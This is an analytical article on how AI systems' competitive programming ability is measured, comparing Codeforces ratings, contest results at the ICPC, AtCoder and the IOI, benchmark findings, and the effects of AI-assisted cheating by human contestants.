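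Commentators have also measured progress from ratings other than 392. The Pulse's newsletter item *OpenAI models' Codeforces elo ratings over time* reports a rise of 44.2% in four months. That matches a rise to 2727 from 1891, the rating OpenAI showed for o1 when it presented o3. Measured from 392, the rise to 2727 would be nearly 600%. Neither percentage is meaningful, because only differences in points matter on an Elo scale.

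Putting 392 at the start of OpenAI's series gives a rise of 2,332 points to o3. The first 416 points separate GPT-4 from GPT-4o, but the rating method changed between them as well as the model. The original GPT-4 would probably have scored above 392 under the later method, which has no zeros to average, so some of the 416 points probably come from the change in calculation.

The other 1,916 points, from GPT-4o to o3, are more reliable because OpenAI reports both ratings in one series. However, OpenAI chose o3's ten programs from a larger number and does not state whether it did the same for GPT-4o. If it did not, and selection added about as many points for o3 as the 407 it added for o1-ioi, improvement in the model itself would still account for about 1,500 points.

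## What have AI systems achieved in programming contests since o3?

In February 2026, Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a specialised reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported a Codeforces rating of 3455, 731 points above o3's 2724.

Google calculated this rating itself, from past contests. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), the test used 222 problems from April to October 2025 and allowed one attempt at each, while o3 was allowed ten. It left out every problem with a difficulty of 1500 or less. This exclusion may matter because AI systems sometimes miss problems far below their rating, as o3 did, whereas a competitor who really performs at 3455 would fail a problem of difficulty 1500 less than once in 70,000 tries. Google DeepMind does not explain how it converted solved problems into a rating.

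The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its method more fully in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It took 114 problems from 14 Division 1 contests held between May and November 2025, and its model wrote 32 programs for each problem. For each, DeepSeek picked ten of the 32 at random, submitted them in random order, and scored the results by the rule OpenAI had used for o3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got a rating of 3206 at its highest reasoning setting, which DeepSeek says would put it 23rd among human competitors. GPT-5.4 got 3168 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3052. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 38-point lead over GPT-5.4 gives it only about a 55% chance of finishing ahead.

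DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rating is 482 points above o3's, even though o3 used a scoring function and DeepSeek's model did not. This is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek's model is stronger. However, DeepSeek's own experts wrote the tests, so some programs that passed may have failed on Codeforces. The contests were also seven to thirteen months old when DeepSeek's report came out, and the report's description of the test gives no training cutoff, so the model may have seen the problems in training.

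Ratings also depend heavily on thinking time and the software around the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rating fell 287 points, to 2919, on the next-lower reasoning setting. *Solvita* (2026) reports that three models rated 2700 to 2850 on their own all passed 3000 when run inside its agent system.

A later DeepSeek table, reproduced by the hosting company DeepInfra, lists DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model at 3471, slightly above Gemini 3 Deep Think. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rating rises to 3348 in this table, perhaps because the model was updated or the contests were different. The table has no Codeforces rating for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

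An independent test gives a reason to doubt that the 3471 rating means much outside DeepSeek's own setup. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) tests models on problems from three years of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). As of 29 October 2026, V4.1 Flash had 40% of the available points, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91%. By DeepSeek's ratings, V4.1 Flash leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 419 points and should finish ahead of it in about 92% of contests. The tests differ, since Vals AI accepts only one final program per problem and gives partial credit, but the format would need to have a very large effect to reverse that lead.

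### Contests under human rules

Contests that AI systems and people enter at the same time avoid several of these problems. The tasks are new, so no model can have trained on them. The organisers choose the tasks and the tests, and the developer cannot rerun the contest if the result is disappointing. Readers can compare the system's score with the human contestants' scores without a rating formula. A single contest is still a small sample, and companies have more reason to publicise a win than a loss.

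| Contest | AI system | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| Three Codeforces rounds, March 2026 | GrandCode | first in each | behind GrandCode in each |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, July 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
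| IOI, August 2026 | Nvidia | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 of 600 |

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives teams of three students five hours and one shared computer, and only fully correct programs count. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems under the same time limit, with GPT-5 solving 11 and an experimental model solving the last on its ninth submission. The winning human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to the newsletter article *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*. The eight failed submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes to OpenAI's result, but penalties only separate teams that solved the same number of problems.

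Google's Gemini system would have come second at the ICPC World Finals. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that it solved one problem that no university team did. Several Gemini agents each proposed solutions, tested them and then improved them using all the agents' attempts, whereas the three students on a team have to take turns at one computer. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

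*GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on the open model Qwen 3.5. One part proposes facts about a problem and checks them on small cases, another writes the solution, and a third generates tests meant to break it. On hard problems, the system also continues reinforcement learning during the contest, so the model changes as it works on the problem.

GrandCode came first in Codeforces rounds 1087, 1088 and 1089. Round 1088 is the important one because it was a combined round, while the other two were only Division 2. GrandCode finished all the problems in that round in 1 hour 41 minutes of the two and a half hours allowed.

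Li and colleagues give two scores for each round. In round 1088, the higher score, 16,511 points, adds up separate submissions that the team made as soon as each program was ready. The lower score, 15,008, comes from a single account, which the team used to submit programs only when the human contestants had nearly finished. Both scores were high enough for first place. They may leave out some penalties for failed attempts, but no problem took more than four tries.

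The programming contest site AtCoder brings leading competitors to Japan for its World Tour Finals. In 2026, OpenAI sponsored the event and entered a system in an exhibition match against the finalists. The system solved all five problems without internet access, and no human solved the third or the fifth, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

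The system won by 4,000 points but struggled with the two hardest problems. After two hours, it had made several failed attempts at them, and it needed about three hours to solve the first. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system had usually finished earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour. He described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it to increase the computing power it used. The Decoder does not report how much computing power that was, so it is impossible to tell how much of its lead the system would have kept on modest hardware.

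An OpenAI system finished behind only five of 330 human contestants at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025). In 2026, Nvidia's system outscored every human contestant with 535.4 points. The top human contestant, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

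Nvidia ran the system during the contest, with the same time limit and 50 submissions per problem as the contestants, and no internet. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) calls it a comparison under equal time and submission limits, but not equal resources. The system used up to 760 high-end Nvidia GPUs and a model fine-tuned on worked solutions to contest problems. It could write 1,800 programs for each task, in five rounds, and used the scores from each round to guide the next.

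The repeated submissions helped a great deal. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the same model averaged 304 points with one program per problem and 502 after five rounds of ten submissions. Ficek and colleagues later ran their standard method on the 2026 problems five times. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the lowest would have lost to Xu by about three points.

Newer general models no longer need most of this help. In Vals AI's test, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both got every point on all three years of IOI problems, including 2026. They could compile and test their programs, but had no internet access and received no scores before submitting a final answer. Each problem took them about half an hour on average and cost $5 to $7. Vals AI ran the test after the 2026 olympiad, but says the models' training ended before that year's problems came out. If that is right,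 a full score with one submission is better evidence of the models' own ability than Nvidia's score of 535.4 with fifty.

### Which of LiveCodeBench Pro's findings still hold?

These results differ greatly from what olympiad medallists found in *LiveCodeBench Pro* in 2025. On its first try, the best model they tested without external tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. The medallists also studied the failed programs and found that models were good at problems that mainly require careful implementation, but poor at those that depend on an original observation or complicated case analysis.

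The score of zero on hard problems is out of date. By September 2025, AI systems had solved ICPC problems that few or no university teams solved. The AtCoder result also undermines the medallists' finding that models were weakest on problems requiring original observations, because the track consisted of such problems. The competitor Psyho, who had beaten an OpenAI system at another AtCoder final in 2025, described the track as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement.

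Overall scores on the benchmark have also risen. Ficek and colleagues measured 83.8% for the open model GLM-5.2, with one program per problem, and 66.4% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025. These figures combine all difficulties, so a model could score high overall while failing most of the hard problems.

The medallists attributed much of the models' success to precise implementation and tool use rather than superior reasoning, and their point about tools has held up better. Google's system at the ICPC, Nvidia's at the IOI and the models that Vals AI tested could all run code, so their scores do not show how well the same models would do by reasoning alone. This matters little when comparing a system with a human contestant, because people can run their programs too.

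### The top of the rating scale

A rating of 3455 is based on comparisons with very few people. In May 2026, the ranking shown beside *D3eef's blog*, a page on a Codeforces mirror, listed seven people above that rating, led by Benq at 3792.

Near the top, small differences in results also have large effects. Suppose that a system meets 100 opponents who are all rated 3500, a much stronger field than any real contest has. If it finishes ahead of 98 of them, its equilibrium rating is about 4176. One place higher, it is

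$$3500 + 400\log_{10} 99 \approx 4298$$

That single place adds 122 points to the rating, whereas finishing ahead of 51 opponents instead of 50 would add only about 7. If the system beats all 100, no finite rating fits the result. The same was true of GPT-4's scoreless runs, which OpenAI counted as 0.

Averaging ratings from separate contests therefore requires a rule for first places, such as a ceiling, and a ceiling of 4000 would give a different average from one of 5000. DeepSeek averages ratings this way, but its description of the method does not mention a ceiling. Its model, rated 3206, probably came first too rarely for this to matter much, but the choice of ceiling could determine most of the rating of a system that usually wins.

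A real account's rating would instead rise contest by contest. Under Codeforces' 2015 rating procedure, a system already far above everyone else would gain about 60 points for each further win, so 20 more wins would raise its rating by about 1,200 points even if the system had not improved. GrandCode played its three rounds under three different usernames, so it did not build up a single rating from them.

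### AI use by human entrants

Codeforces restricts the use of AI in its contests. According to Li and colleagues, the site may remove accounts it suspects of using AI and watches high-ranking accounts especially closely. Enforcement is difficult because most people compete from home or a university campus. *FAIR* (2025), a study of AI in programming contests, contrasts this with the ICPC and the IOI, where supervisors are in the room.

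Competitors had begun to worry about AI-assisted cheating by January 2025, when a Codeforces user wrote a post titled *Deepseek Threat?*, surprised that a DeepSeek model had solved problems of difficulty up to 2000. In the ranking beside that post, the top competitor was rated 3898 and the tenth-best 3379. In May 2026, those ratings were 3792 and 3376. If many AI-assisted accounts had reached the top and stayed there, both should have risen. The rankings cover only ten people, though, and most cheating could be happening much lower down, where accounts attract less attention.

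Cheating in Codeforces contests could distort the ratings of AI models in two opposite ways. Suppose a person rated 1500 uses AI and performs like someone rated 2800. A model that finishes just behind this person in a simulated contest appears to have lost to a weak opponent, which lowers its rating. But OpenAI and DeepSeek also give a model the median score of the people who solved the same problem. If AI-assisted entrants solve it faster than others, they raise that median, and the model gets more points. Both effects are hard to measure because the cheats who remain in the standings are those who weren't detected.
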